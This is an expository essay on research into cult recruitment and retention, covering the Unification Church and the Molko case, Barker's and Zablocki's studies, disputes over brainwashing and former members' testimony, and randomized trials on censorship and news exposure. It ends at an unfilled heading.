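On 17 October 1988, six of the seven justices allowed the claims for fraud, emotional distress and repayment to go ahead. Mosk reasoned that the state may not judge a religious belief but may regulate conduct, and that hiding a group's identity to bring outsiders into a highly structured environment is conduct. He contrasted the two recruits with a novice who enters a monastery knowing what it is. The court rejected Leal's claim of false imprisonment because she had admitted that nobody restrained or threatened her. She stayed because she feared her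 family would be damned if she left, and the law protects the preaching of such beliefs.

The court in *Molko* noted that respected authorities disagreed about whether brainwashing exists, and held that this disagreement was enough to leave the question for a jury. It decided only that former members could try to prove their case, not that anyone had been brainwashed, though the ruling is sometimes treated as a judgment on mind control.

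Justice Carl Anderson, who dissented on the main claims, drew on what Molko and Leal had said under oath. Molko complained about the lectures and threatened to hit a member who was following him. He doubted that Moon was the Messiah and told other members so. He stayed partly because he wanted to know two of the women better. Leal had received little emotional support at home and said that "large doses of attention and listening and care" kept her at Boonville. Anderson concluded that both had kept their ability to think and choose. The evidence he cited also suggests that the church could keep people who had not yet accepted its doctrine because they liked the people who taught it.

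### Lofland's five stages

The American sociologist John Lofland studied the church's first American group in the early 1960s, and in the later 1970s he described how its methods had changed. He divided the new methods into five stages, which he called picking up, hooking, encapsulating, loving and committing. They match Molko's experience closely, although Lofland had worked them out before Molko arrived in San Francisco.

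Picking up meant making casual contact in a public place, and hooking took place at the dinner, where guests received flattering attention and heard general talk about social problems. According to Lofland, members were supposed to find out what interested each guest and write down these "hooks" so that others at the centre could use them. The group therefore collected information about individuals and acted on it, at least at this stage.

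Encapsulating took place at the farm, where a full timetable took up guests' attention, members were their only company, and tiredness made it harder to think things over. Lofland thought loving was the core of the process. Guests felt cared for by a whole group and wanted to keep that feeling. In a memoir discussed in The New York Review of Books, a former member named Chris wrote of finding "the warmth and free acceptance for which I had been searching". He contrasted it with college, where people could share a bathroom or a classroom all year without getting close.

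Recruits committed in small steps. Chris signed up for another week at the farm and then for three more. Molko agreed to a dinner, a night, a few more days, a weekend and a course before anybody asked him for money. None of these steps required him to decide whether to give up his career to follow a Korean Messiah, which he would presumably have refused to do on the first evening. Recruiters only had to get him to agree to the next step, and could see each time whether he had, so they did not need to predict several weeks ahead whether he would give up his career.

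### Ties inside and outside the group

Lofland's earlier work produced the best-known model of religious conversion in sociology. For *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) observed a small West Coast group that expected God to restore the world by 1967. They disguised all the names, but the group was the Unification Church's first American mission (Encyclopedia of Religion and Society). The missionary, whom they called Miss Lee, won five committed converts in two years. By mid-1963 the group had 21 converts, including her, and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of them.

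They proposed seven conditions for conversion, which together work like a funnel that lets fewer and fewer people through:

- The person has felt acute tension for a long time.
- He tends to see problems in religious terms, not psychiatric or political ones.
- He thinks of himself as a religious seeker.
- He meets the group at a turning point, for example after leaving a job or failing at college.
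- He forms a bond of affection with one or more members.
- He has no strong ties outside the group, or nothing in those ties holds him back.
- He has intensive, daily contact with members.

The first six conditions were enough to make someone profess the belief. The seventh made that person a "total convert," who gave the group time and money.

Affection usually came before belief. Miss Lee had moved into the Korean founder's house because she enjoyed his company, though she could not yet accept his message intellectually. Her first American convert, a housewife, had two close friends among her neighbours. Both joined, followed by the husband of one of them and then his workmate. Lofland and Stark summed up the last step of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

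Ties to outsiders discouraged people from joining. Many converts had recently moved or had no friend close enough to notice the change in them. A German immigrant who was strongly attached to his mother told her about his new faith only months after he had settled into it. A newly married student was close to joining when his wife, who had tried to share his interest, became visibly uncomfortable at the meetings. One night he came in crying and said he was finished with the group, although he still thought its message was probably true. He stopped believing only months later, so his wife's influence changed his behavior before it changed his beliefs.

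The strongest evidence for the effect of surroundings concerns the seventh condition. Miss Lee's first American converts professed belief for many months but did little about it. They became fully active after she moved in with one couple, a few dozen yards from the others. Another woman resisted for about 11 months before members persuaded her to give up her flat and live with them. Within two months she had gone from lukewarm belief to complete dedication. The researchers already knew these people's views, and the changes came soon after their surroundings changed. But the woman may have agreed to move in because her commitment was already growing.

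The study's obvious weakness as a test is that Lofland and Stark built the model from the same converts they used to support it. They also granted that the converts' troubles were similar to many other people's, and that a great many others suffered worse tensions without joining anything. Testing whether the seven conditions are sufficient would require finding people who met all seven and seeing whether any failed to convert.

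David Snow and Cynthia Phillips tested the model in 1980 on American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. They objected that converts learn from their new group to see their old lives as troubled, so the tension they report from before conversion may partly be a product of it. Almost anyone, if asked, can also find a turning point in their recent past. Friends and relatives outside the movement often caused no difficulty and sometimes helped bring people in. Of the model's seven conditions, bonds with members and intensive contact with them had the most support.

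In 1984 Arthur Greil and David Rudy compared ten case studies of conversion and similarly found that the process depends on the kind of group. Weak outside ties matter most where joining means breaking with one's former life and taking on a role others look down on. A group that lets its members keep their jobs and families has less reason to loosen those ties.

Molko and Leal also fit the model badly in one respect, because neither was looking for a religion and Leal was trying to avoid one. In the early 1960s, Lofland and Stark saw members go to religious gatherings and pose as seekers to meet real ones. By 1979 the church was getting people to dinner under a false description, so it could reach some people whom the model would have ruled out. The turning point, the new friendships and the constant contact still fit the model.

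A group can produce friendships without knowing in advance who will like whom. A guest in a house full of attentive young people will probably take to at least one of them, just as a prisoner in Peking was likely to find at least one cell mate he could identify with. Lofland and Stark noticed this resemblance and cited Schein. Their findings also show where the method fails. The student with the unhappy wife had strong bonds inside the group, but it lost him because of her, and she was outside its control.

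### Barker's British study

Conversion stories leave out nearly everyone who attended a workshop but didn't join. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, set out to include them in her study of the Unification Church, *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Barker (2011) says in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that a member of the church had asked whether she would study it. She spent about two years negotiating terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of the British membership, with partial names, from which she could draw a random sample.

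She interviewed the members in that sample, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups of people from similar backgrounds with no connection to the church. Field's catalogue entry in *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists questionnaires from 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend them in 1978 and 1979. Few studies of new religions had anything comparable. Barker's (1986) sharpest criticism in her review of the field, *Religious Movements*, was that hardly anybody used control groups.

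She joked there that sociologists' explanations covered so much that a reader might wonder why all young adults were not members. One research team had found nine reasons people joined cults, including to find a family, to rebel against their parents, and to seek security or adventure. Such reasons apply to almost every young person, so they can't be used to identify the few who join.

The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book, reported that two thirds of the members in the West were men and that most were middle-class and in their twenties. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, adds that they were disproportionately white and well educated. But this profile also fits a huge number of people who never joined, including many who went to a workshop.

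In Barker's comparisons, the most troubled and suggestible workshop guests tended not to join, or left soon after joining, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the workshops had overpowered weak minds. Joiners more often came from conventional, caring homes and wanted to do something useful with their lives. Barker also reported that psychological tests comparing members with the general population had found little sign that members were unusually weak or disturbed, although some clinical psychologists strongly disputed those results. People were attracted to the church for different reasons, and she thinks outsiders have underrated the appeal of its religious teaching.

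Research on families has been no more successful at identifying future members. Maron, in *Family Environment as a Factor in Vulnerability to Cult Involvement*, compared 35 families with a child in a cult and 35 families from community centres and churches. The two groups differed on only one of ten scales, independence. Ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one such difference about 40 per cent of the time even if the families were alike (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The parents were also describing their homes in retrospect, and those with a child in a cult came from a support group's convention, so they may have been searching their memories for a cause.

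In Barker's model, therefore, joining depends on both the person and the surroundings. Some people were more open to the church than others, but nobody at dinner could have predicted which of the people there would still be members two years later.

### What happened to 1,000 guests

Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. The numbers usually quoted from her book, per 1,000 guests, are as follows.

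| Outcome | Guests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No further involvement | About 900 |
| Joined for more than a week | About 80 |
| Still members two years later (included in the row above) | Fewer than 40 |

About 20 guests are in neither of the first two rows. Presumably most of them joined and left within days.

Some summaries of the book put the share of guests who joined for more than a week at 10 per cent, and others put it at 8 per cent. In later accounts, Barker reports that 90 per cent of the guests did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. If 100 in 1,000 joined and more than half of them left, fewer than 50 remained, which agrees with the table. The 10 per cent figure probably counts everyone who joined, however briefly, and the difference does not affect the argument over brainwashing.

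The church lost most of its recruits within two years. It had started with 80 or 100, depending on how they are counted, and fewer than 40 remained.

The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts in the United States at about the same time, and Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers. He also found that those who joined had weaker ties outside the group than those who stayed for some time and then dropped out, which supports Lofland and Stark on that point. But his sample was small. If ten of 104 people join, the true rate could be from about 5 to 17 per cent. The two studies are therefore consistent with a stable rate of joining but cannot establish one.

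High turnover also explains why the church looked more powerful than it was. Barker estimated in 1986 that it had never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West at one time, although 30,000 or more may have passed through during the 1970s. She points out that people were more likely to count converts than defectors, and that both the church and its opponents had reasons to exaggerate, because the church wanted to seem successful and its opponents wanted to show that it was a threat.

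Even a careful visitor to a centre would have overestimated how many recruits become committed, because members who stay longer are more likely to be there during a visit. Suppose that 80 people join each year, and that half stay for six months and half for four years. At any given time the centre will have about 20 short-term members (40 × 0.5) and 160 long-term ones (40 × 4). The visitor will find that eight members in nine are deeply committed, although half of all recruits leave after six months. These lengths of stay are invented, but the same bias arises wherever some people leave early. Selection alone would produce a roomful of devoted members, even if life in the group changed nobody.

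### Two readings of the same numbers

Parents at the time were hearing that the church's techniques were almost irresistible and irreversible, and many paid large sums to have their adult children kidnapped and deprogrammed. Barker replied that, by her figures, nine in ten guests had resisted the techniques and most of the others had reversed the effects on their own. In her 1986 review, she concluded that mind control could hardly be an adequate explanation for membership.

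Defenders of the mind-control explanation read the same numbers differently. They thought it remarkable that almost 4 per cent of the people who came to a short workshop were full-time members two years later. By comparison, they said, only about 1 per cent of the audience at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies came forward at the end, and those people then went home to their jobs and families. They also argued that failing to recruit most people does not disprove mind control, since no responsible expert had ever claimed that it works on everyone.

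Barker's numbers refute the claim that the workshops were irresistible. A recruiter who wanted one particular guest to join would have failed more than nine times in ten. But a method can fail with most people and still have a large effect on a few. If 4 per cent of patients recover after taking a drug, the drug works if nobody recovers without it, but it may do nothing if 4 per cent recover anyway.

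The comparison with Billy Graham does not settle the matter either, because people at a rally had come to hear a sermon, while the workshop guests had already agreed to spend time living with the group. The yield of nearly 4 per cent also reflects much more than a short workshop, since those who remained after two years had gone on to further courses and then to months of communal life. The fishing net is a poor comparison too, because if mind control is defined by its methods, whatever their results, finding those methods at Boonville does not show how much they achieved.

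The count is compatible with very different stories about the guests. Here are three of them:

- Forty of the 1,000 are certain to join, and the rest never would.
- Two hundred have a one-in-five chance of joining, and the rest have none.
- All 1,000 have the same chance, one in 25.

Each of these gives 40 members on average. In the first, who joins depends entirely on what the guests are like when they arrive, while in the last the guests are all alike and who joins is a matter of chance. Counting more guests would not help to choose between the three if every new thousand is a random draw from the same large population, because all three then predict the same average and the same variation between thousands, with a standard deviation of about six.

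None of the three stories shows what the workshop contributed. The 40 who were certain to join might have done so after reading a leaflet, in which case the workshop only found them. Or they might have joined only after weeks of constant company. The workshop's influence is the share of people who joined under this arrangement minus the share who would have joined under some other one. Barker's comparison groups show how joiners differed from other people, but they cannot be used to estimate that second share.

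The same difficulty affects claims that deprogramming works. Most members left within two years anyway, so one who leaves after three days in a motel with deprogrammers might have left without them. Barker adds that kidnapped members often went back to the movement more fanatical than before, so in some cases the deprogrammers may have prolonged a membership that would have ended on its own.

The church habitually hid its name from potential recruits. Recruiters told Molko that people who knew the name beforehand tended not to listen, and Mosk likewise expected that some potential members would stay away if they were told the truth. If so, controlling information increased the number who joined, partly by changing who came to the lectures. The effect on attendance could be large even if the weeks at the farm changed nobody's mind, but there are no figures for how many guests an honest invitation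 would have brought.

A proper comparison would randomly assign people who had already accepted an invitation to one of two groups. One group would live at the farm in constant company, while the other would hear the same lectures during the day and go home to their friends in the evening. The researchers would then follow everyone for two years, including those who left on the first night. Because assignment was random, any large difference in membership would be due to the living arrangements. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in membership from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, the trial would need about 1,100 people in each group, roughly as many as all the guests Barker followed. Testing concealment in the same way would mean deceiving people into joining a religion, which no ethics committee would allow.

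A weaker test could compare people who got a place at a workshop with applicants who missed it because it was full or the date changed. Barker had questionnaires from 1,621 applicants, but those who applied and did not come may have lost interest, and they would have been less likely to join in any case. Comparing Boonville with London has a similar flaw. Boonville had a reputation for being more systematic and effective, but many of its guests were young travellers passing through San Francisco, who might have joined in greater numbers wherever the church had met them.

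## Former members' accounts and the dispute over brainwashing

More than half of the people who joined the Unification Church in London left within two years. The American sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that the idea of brainwashing is useful only for explaining how groups keep members, not how they recruit them. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), he treated it as one of several things that can make a religious community harder to leave. Zablocki (2005) set out his full theory while defending it against a critic. Much of the evidence about why people stay comes from those who eventually left, and scholars have disagreed for decades about how much to trust their accounts.

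### Zablocki's theory of exit costs

Exit costs are what a person expects to lose by leaving, and Zablocki measures them by the size of the bribe it would take to get the person to leave. Someone who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would refuse anything under $1 million. In religious groups the losses are mostly emotional and spiritual, so they are harder to put in dollars.

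The theory does not try to explain recruitment. It assumes that charismatic leaders can find followers easily, and asks how some of these followers become "deployable agents", who go on obeying when nobody is watching them. Zablocki had studied the Bruderhof, a Christian communal movement, and thought that its way of remaking members resembled what Lifton and Schein had described in China. He divided the process into three phases:

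- Stripping: the group attacks the member's old convictions and relationships until he badly needs new ones.
- Identification: the member imitates the people around him and starts to rely on them for both beliefs and comfort.
- Symbolic death and rebirth: he feels like a new person and takes pride in the new convictions as his own.

The group alternates between harshness and affection, somewhat at random, while the member confesses, studies and confesses again. This makes him ready to believe whatever the leader currently teaches, which Zablocki calls "hyper credulity". It also makes his self-esteem depend on belonging to the group, which Zablocki calls "relational enmeshment". Each change strengthens the other. Giving up his convictions is painful, so he turns to the only people who seem to understand the pain, those who have been through it.

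By the end, a member who left would lose his friends, his self-respect and the beliefs that justified his sacrifices. Zablocki thinks the prospect of such losses shows in the panic some members feel when the group threatens to cut them off. Someone that frightened of leaving will usually see obeying the next order as the lesser evil.

Anthony and Robbins, two opponents of brainwashing theory, report a finding that fits this account in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* (2004). The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found that converts to the Unification Church felt less distress after joining. The closer they felt to the group, the more their distress fell, but this closeness also made it stressful to think about leaving. A member who expects his old troubles to return has a reason to stay even if nobody threatens him. However, the converts reported their own distress, and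 their relief may not have lasted.

Zablocki believes that high exit costs can make people comply even with a demand for suicide. Jim Jones and over 900 of his followers died in November 1978 at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, but their deaths cannot show how much people will do merely because they dread leaving. As Barker points out, it is not certain that all of them were willing. Nearly 300 were under 17, the babies had cyanide squirted down their throats, and several people were shot as they tried to escape into the jungle.

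### Why raising exit costs takes little knowledge of the member

A member may start to doubt because of a quarrel, a letter from home or a prophecy that fails. A group would have to know the member well to answer each doubt with the right argument. Making it harder to leave discourages the member from acting on any doubt, whatever caused it.

Suppose members leave in any month when the attraction of leaving outweighs what they would lose by it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reaching that point in a given month. After a year, 28 per cent will still be there (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). The group can increase what members would lose without knowing what will tempt any of them to leave, or when. If this lowers the monthly chance to 2 per cent, 78 per cent will remain after a year (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78).

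The group also provides much of what a member would lose by leaving. If his home, his work and all his friends come through the group, its leaders can be fairly sure, without studying his character, that leaving would hurt him. Zablocki adds that members' ties are largely interchangeable, because members are attached to the whole network more than to particular people. The group therefore does not need to find the right friend for each newcomer.

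Zablocki's theory also predicts that a group will need to watch and correct its members less as they become deployable. The group could send a deployable member to another city with an order nobody had foreseen during his training, and still expect him to carry it out. The leaders could predict his behaviour because they had changed him, even if they had understood little about him at the start.

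The process Zablocki describes still involves information about the person, since it includes repeated confession. He calls his model "mechanism-centered", meaning that it describes a process and leaves the differences between people for later research. He compares it to Asch's account of conformity, which describes how a group puts pressure on people but not who will resist. Zablocki believes that some people are immune to brainwashing and that others take more effort than most, so a leader may still need to consider these differences even though the model leaves them out.

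### What would show the theory false

Zablocki's theory of brainwashing makes twelve predictions, several of which could fail. Members should face higher exit costs after the process than before it, and their obedience should outlast it. Zablocki says the prediction about obedience fails in any group whose members obey uncritically only while the process is going on. The group should also spend less on surveillance, and save more by doing so than the process costs to run.

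He suggests a way to tell obedience from sincere agreement when a group's doctrine is changing. Obedient followers always change their minds after the leader does, and quickly, whereas followers who sincerely agree with the leader may change theirs first.

These tests could refute the theory, but positive results would not show that a group had brainwashed anyone. Supporters of ordinary political parties also change their views to match their leaders'. A contented nun might refuse a large bribe to leave her convent, so the size of the bribe someone refuses cannot show whether they feel trapped or happy.

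Selection can also make exit costs seem to rise. Suppose a group has ten members, five of whom would leave for $1,000 and five for $100,000. The average bribe needed to make a member leave is $50,500. If the first five leave, the average becomes $100,000, although nobody has changed. Researchers would therefore have to question the same people twice, as Zablocki proposes, and also compare them with similar members who had not been through the process, since people usually become more attached to a job or a marriage over time too.

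### Anthony's critique and Zablocki's reply

The psychologist Dick Anthony criticised the theory in a 103-page chapter published in 2001. His main objection was that Zablocki was in effect claiming that members lose their free will, which Anthony considered unscientific because no observation could refute it. Zablocki replied that he had called leaving very difficult, not impossible. He compared members to battered wives, who often overestimate what they would lose by leaving, though some overcome their fear and leave. Zablocki has the better argument on this point, because the prospect of a large loss can affect what people do without removing their ability to choose.

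Anthony also argued that the research on Chinese prisons contradicted the theory. Lifton and Schein had found very few converts, those few had already been inclined to convert, and physical force had made the prisoners take part. Zablocki answered that the Chinese used force to get hold of people and brainwashing to keep them, whereas cults use charisma to attract them. But because the Chinese prisoners could not leave, their obedience is poor evidence of how well exit costs hold people who are free to go.

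Anthony's best objection was that defenders of the theory should at least have to show that totalistic groups lose fewer members than other groups do, preferably with evidence that current members want to leave and find it very hard. Zablocki had acknowledged that there was no evidence of lower turnover, but he replied that turnover was the wrong measure because a group can lose many of its members and still have a stable, highly committed core.

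That is possible, since the theory covers only members who have gone through the whole process. But selection would also leave a committed core, as it may have done in London. Asking current members whether they want to leave would be a better test than turnover or bribes, because it could distinguish members who are trapped from those who are content, provided they were willing to answer honestly.

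Zablocki then divided Anthony's chapter into 98 propositions. He asked whether each one disputed his theory, was relevant and was correct, and found that none met all three conditions. This result carries little weight because he was judging his own critic. For example, he marked the objection about turnover as incorrect, although he did not deny the turnover in his reply and argued only that it was the wrong thing to measure.

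### Lalich's "bounded choice"

The sociologist Janja Lalich spent years in the Democratic Workers Party, which she came to regard as a political cult. Kent and Lindquist (2019) summarise her later theory of "bounded choice" in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*. Lalich holds that members keep their free will and remain responsible for what they do, but that they choose within "a narrow realm of constraint and control, dedication and duty". Like Zablocki, she thinks brainwashing typically plays no part in the first stages of recruitment.

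Exit costs and bounded choice can explain the same behaviour in different ways. A member with high exit costs considers leaving and decides that she would lose too much. A member whose choices have narrowed may never seriously consider it, because the devotion that makes her work for the group also makes leaving unthinkable. She might be unable to tell a researcher what bribe would persuade her to leave, and she might sincerely say that she was free. Barker met members of apparently authoritarian groups who insisted that they felt freer than they had before joining.

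Outsiders will find it hard to decide when a devoted person's choices have become too narrow, since duty also leads doctors and parents to rule out many options. Lalich had been a member of her own group, which probably helped her see how its members reasoned, but her experience cannot show how often other groups narrow their members' choices in this way.

### Two surveys of former members

Zablocki's and Lalich's theories both need evidence from many people. Langone (2005), a psychologist in the network of cult critics, compared two surveys of former members, one published by Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and colleagues in 1986 and one he published himself in 1992.

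| | Conway and colleagues | Langone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 426 | 301 |
| Groups they had belonged to | 48 | 101 |
| Deprogrammed | 70 per cent | 13 per cent |
| From the Unification Church | 44 per cent | 5 per cent |
| From the survey's five largest groups | 76 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Average age at joining | 21 | 24.8 |
| Average years in the group | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Both surveys recruited people by snowball sampling, in which each contact leads to others. Conway and colleagues reached people with closer ties to parents' organisations, which explains why so many of their respondents had been deprogrammed. In Langone's sample, 60 per cent had left their groups without outside intervention, and another 9 per cent had been expelled.

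The longer average membership in Langone's survey, 6.7 years against 2.7, does not necessarily mean that its groups had a stronger hold on people. Deprogrammers cut memberships short, and nobody knows how long those people would otherwise have stayed. The surveys also covered different groups and people of different ages. Neither average describes everyone who joins, because people who leave after a fortnight are unlikely to join a network of former members, and the surveys exclude anyone who never leaves.

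How former members left also affects their accounts. In her 1986 review, Barker reported that several studies had found that those who left of their own accord condemned their groups considerably less than those who had been deprogrammed. Anthony and Robbins add that deprogrammed people, and those with a lot of contact with anti-cult networks, are more likely to say they were brainwashed.

The make-up of a sample could therefore greatly change its results. If 80 per cent of deprogrammed people said they were brainwashed, and only 20 per cent of everyone else did, then 62 per cent of a sample like that of Conway and colleagues would say so (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), compared with about 28 per cent of one like Langone's (0.13 × 80 + 0.87 × 20). These rates are invented, but they show how two surveys could disagree widely even if the groups had treated everyone in the same way.

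Deprogramming may teach people to describe their past as brainwashing. But families may also have been more willing to pay for a kidnapping when a relative was in an especially controlling group, in which case those who were deprogrammed had more to condemn. The surveys cannot separate these explanations.

Langone thinks the early cases shaped the views of a generation of critics. Many of the parents who set up the first organisations had children in the Unification Church, often at Boonville, where recruitment was unusually systematic. They came to associate cults with Boonville. By the late 1980s few such cases were arriving, and most newcomers had walked out of very different groups after many years. The critics' views became more nuanced as they listened to these former members.

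Public opinion also affected how former members' stories were received, because people who were hostile to cults already found claims of brainwashing plausible. After Jonestown, a researcher asked residents of Washington about several religious movements, including one he had made up. Barker reports that one in ten claimed to have heard of the invented group and more than a quarter disliked it. Almost a third were willing to see cult members forced to rejoin their families.

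Kent and Lindquist cite a study by Zablocki that compared 105 former members of new religious communities with 176 current members and 109 members of non-religious communes. The former members answered no less consistently than either of the other groups. This is a reason not to dismiss former members as a class as careless witnesses, but people can give the same mistaken explanation every time they are asked.

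### The clinicians and their critics

Margaret Singer, the psychologist who did most to bring brainwashing theory into American courts, had interviewed nearly 300 current and former cult members by 1979. She was struck by how similar their accounts were. She believed the groups held on to people through social and psychological pressures that limited their relationships and discouraged reasoning, whether or not the leaders intended this. Clinicians had reason to take their patients' distress seriously, whatever had caused it.

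Singer and the psychiatrist Samuel Benson gave evidence for David Molko and Tracy Leal against the Unification Church. They defined coercive persuasion as the systematic manipulation of the social influences around a recruit until he "loses the capacity to exercise his own free will and judgment". This is a much stronger claim than Zablocki's, since they were describing recruitment and said that the recruit could no longer choose.

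The American Psychological Association opposed Singer and Benson's evidence in a brief to the California Supreme Court. It argued that psychologists did not generally accept their theory and that nobody could check the data behind it. It also said that they had relied on partial sources and had not shown that the church caused the harm they found in former members. It pointed out that their list of manipulative methods included affection, lectures, prayer and singing. The association concluded that, without proper science, their theory was only a negative judgment on a religion.

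Twenty-three scholars also signed the brief, including Barker, Robbins and James T. Richardson. In March 1987 the Association asked to withdraw its own signature. It explained in 1989 that it had done so for procedural reasons and had never rejected the brief as inaccurate in substance. The withdrawal was therefore not an endorsement of Singer, but it means the brief cannot be treated as the Association's settled position.

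The critics' case also rested on field research. Anthony and Robbins cite Saul Levine, a Toronto psychiatrist who studied several hundred young people in radical groups and found that more than 90 per cent returned home within two years. Galanter found that 90 per cent of the Unification Church converts he studied had already been involved in another new religious movement, which suggests that they were looking for such a group. In response to the claim that cults use hypnosis, Anthony and Robbins say researchers agree that hypnosis cannot make people act against their own interests.

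The sociologist Massimo Introvigne argues in *Brainwashing* that the accusation is circular. Critics conclude that a group brainwashes people, he says, because they cannot imagine anyone freely accepting such strange beliefs. He would prosecute groups for real crimes such as violence and sexual abuse. The circularity objection works against anyone who infers brainwashing from beliefs alone, but it has less force against Zablocki, who defines brainwashing by what a group observably does to its members, whatever they believe.

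### Where the two sides talk past each other

Kent and Lindquist argue that the two sides often use "brainwashing" for different things, some for a programme that a group runs and others for the state of mind that the programme is supposed to produce. The prisoners in Korea, for example, went through such a programme, but it hardly ever changed their beliefs.

Zablocki's definition partly solves this problem. It covers the activities "whether or not they are successful", so researchers can test his predictions about their effects separately. But most people who hear that someone was brainwashed will assume that the brainwashing worked.

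The two sides have also been explaining different outcomes. Singer's evidence in court and Barker's workshop counts concern how people join, while Zablocki's theory concerns how groups keep some of them. A low rate of joining refutes the claim that recruitment is irresistible, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to leave after ten years. Barker accepts both points in her later work. After interviewing a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed to be a suicide bomber, she concluded that social influences had controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree".

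Personal interests have made agreement harder. Some groups have sponsored conferences and hired scholars as consultants, and scholars on both sides have appeared as expert witnesses. Anthony was a devotee of the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba, and Lalich had been in a group she thought harmful. Kent and Lindquist mention such histories but do not think they necessarily distort research. Kent is himself a party to the dispute, and their article defends his work on Scientology against another sociologist, Lorne Dawson.

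That exchange includes a good example of how to use former members' accounts. Kent had studied the Rehabilitation Project Force, an internal Scientology programme that he considered a form of brainwashing used to retain members. Dawson objected to his reliance on former members and suspected him of a political motive. Kent replied that none of the former members he interviewed had been deprogrammed, and that his sources also included court decisions, the organisation's own documents and a current Scientologist. Such evidence can establish what a programme required of people even if every former member is hostile to it.

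### What testimony can show about how people changed

Former members are good witnesses to events. They can say when they slept, who read their letters and what happened to people who asked to leave, and researchers can check such details against documents or other witnesses' accounts. They can also report what they were afraid of losing, which is hard to learn any other way.

Like the returned prisoners, former members are much less reliable on why they changed. Someone who slept little, made close friends and heard daily lectures cannot tell from memory which of these mattered most. Barker notes that people's accounts of joining and leaving become more selective over time. CREST's *How Beliefs May Come and Go*, an article from a research centre on security threats, adds that leaving changes how people see the whole experience. Leavers tend to emphasise the worst parts of their story if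 the people around them disapprove of the group.

Surveys of former members may overstate or understate how hard it is to leave. People may exaggerate the difficulty because it helps explain why they stayed so long. But these surveys include only people who left, so those who find it hardest to leave are probably missing.

Former members also know little about what their leaders predicted. A member may remember that a friend arrived just as he was about to pack his bags. He usually cannot tell whether someone had foreseen his crisis, had noticed him looking unhappy at breakfast, or had sent a friend to everyone that week. Leaders' notes and instructions could settle this in some cases, but even many members' recollections could not.

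To find out how people change, researchers would have to interview them when they join and repeatedly afterward, including those who leave early and those who never leave. They could then compare what people said at the time with what they remembered later. Such a study would show when beliefs, friendships and what members stood to lose by leaving changed. It would not show what caused the changes without something like random assignment.

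## Experiments that change people's information, contacts or routine

No ethics committee would let researchers isolate people for months and control whom they met to see whether their beliefs changed, but researchers can randomly assign volunteers to a milder change in one part of their lives, such as the news they read or the people they sit with. If everyone in the treated group gets the same change, the trial also tests whether people can be influenced without knowledge of them as individuals.

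Many of these trials report their results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers are spread. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and an effect of 1 SD moves them to about the 84th.

### Students behind China's internet censorship

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, removed part of an existing government control, internet censorship, for some students. They recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside the 331 who already used software to bypass the censorship. They gave a random two thirds of the others free use of such software for 18 months. They also encouraged some students to read foreign news, first with four newsletters about blocked websites and then with four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find the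 answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times.

Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students who got only the software never switched it on, and fewer than 5 per cent of the active users among them regularly read foreign news. The newsletters made little difference, but the quizzes increased reading. While they ran, students who had switched on the software read the newspaper for about 5.6 minutes a week, and many were still reading it a year after the payments stopped.

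These students came to trust the central government 1.58 points less on a ten-point scale. They expected the economy to grow by 5.9 per cent in 2017, almost a percentage point less than other students expected, and they were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They were no more likely to protest. Across all outcomes combined, the median student in this group rose from the 47th percentile to the 55th, or about 0.2 standard deviations on a bell curve. About a quarter of the students dropped out before the end, but at similar rates in every group.

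The effects were largest among students who had known little about censored events or had thought well of the government, so loyalty did not make students less susceptible. The effects also came from very little reading. Students spent an average of 3.4 more minutes a week reading the newspaper, which would come to about three hours over a year, although they also began to spend more time on Wikipedia.

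Chen and Yang think students had ignored foreign news because they underestimated how much it would tell them. If so, a government can leave gaps in its censorship, because people who have never used them see little reason to start. The trial also could not rule out that the students had simply formed a habit of reading the newspaper.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

The Beijing trial inspired a similar one in the United States by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find people who watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative channel, and hardly any CNN, which was much more critical of President Trump. In Picot's interview, *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they explain that they paid viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks in September 2020 and quizzed them to check that they watched. All 763 people in the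 trial had said they were willing to switch, and about 40 per cent were offered the payment.

The paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. Afterwards they rated Trump about three points lower on a scale of warmth, and their confidence that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad was 0.20 SD lower. They had also learned facts that CNN covered and Fox did not, but they liked CNN no better than before and their choice for president did not change. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that their views on policing, race and climate change hardly moved. Two months later, they had almost fully returned to their old viewing habits and opinions. A summary of the trial in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) mentions some longer-term effects, but these were not statistically significant after correction for the number of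 outcomes tested.

The Fox viewers watched CNN for more than 20 hours but changed less than the students did after a few hours of reading. The two trials measured different things, but outside information may well have more effect on people who have had less of it. American viewers had already heard a lot of criticism of Trump, even if not on Fox.

### Newer trials with newspapers, creators and feeds

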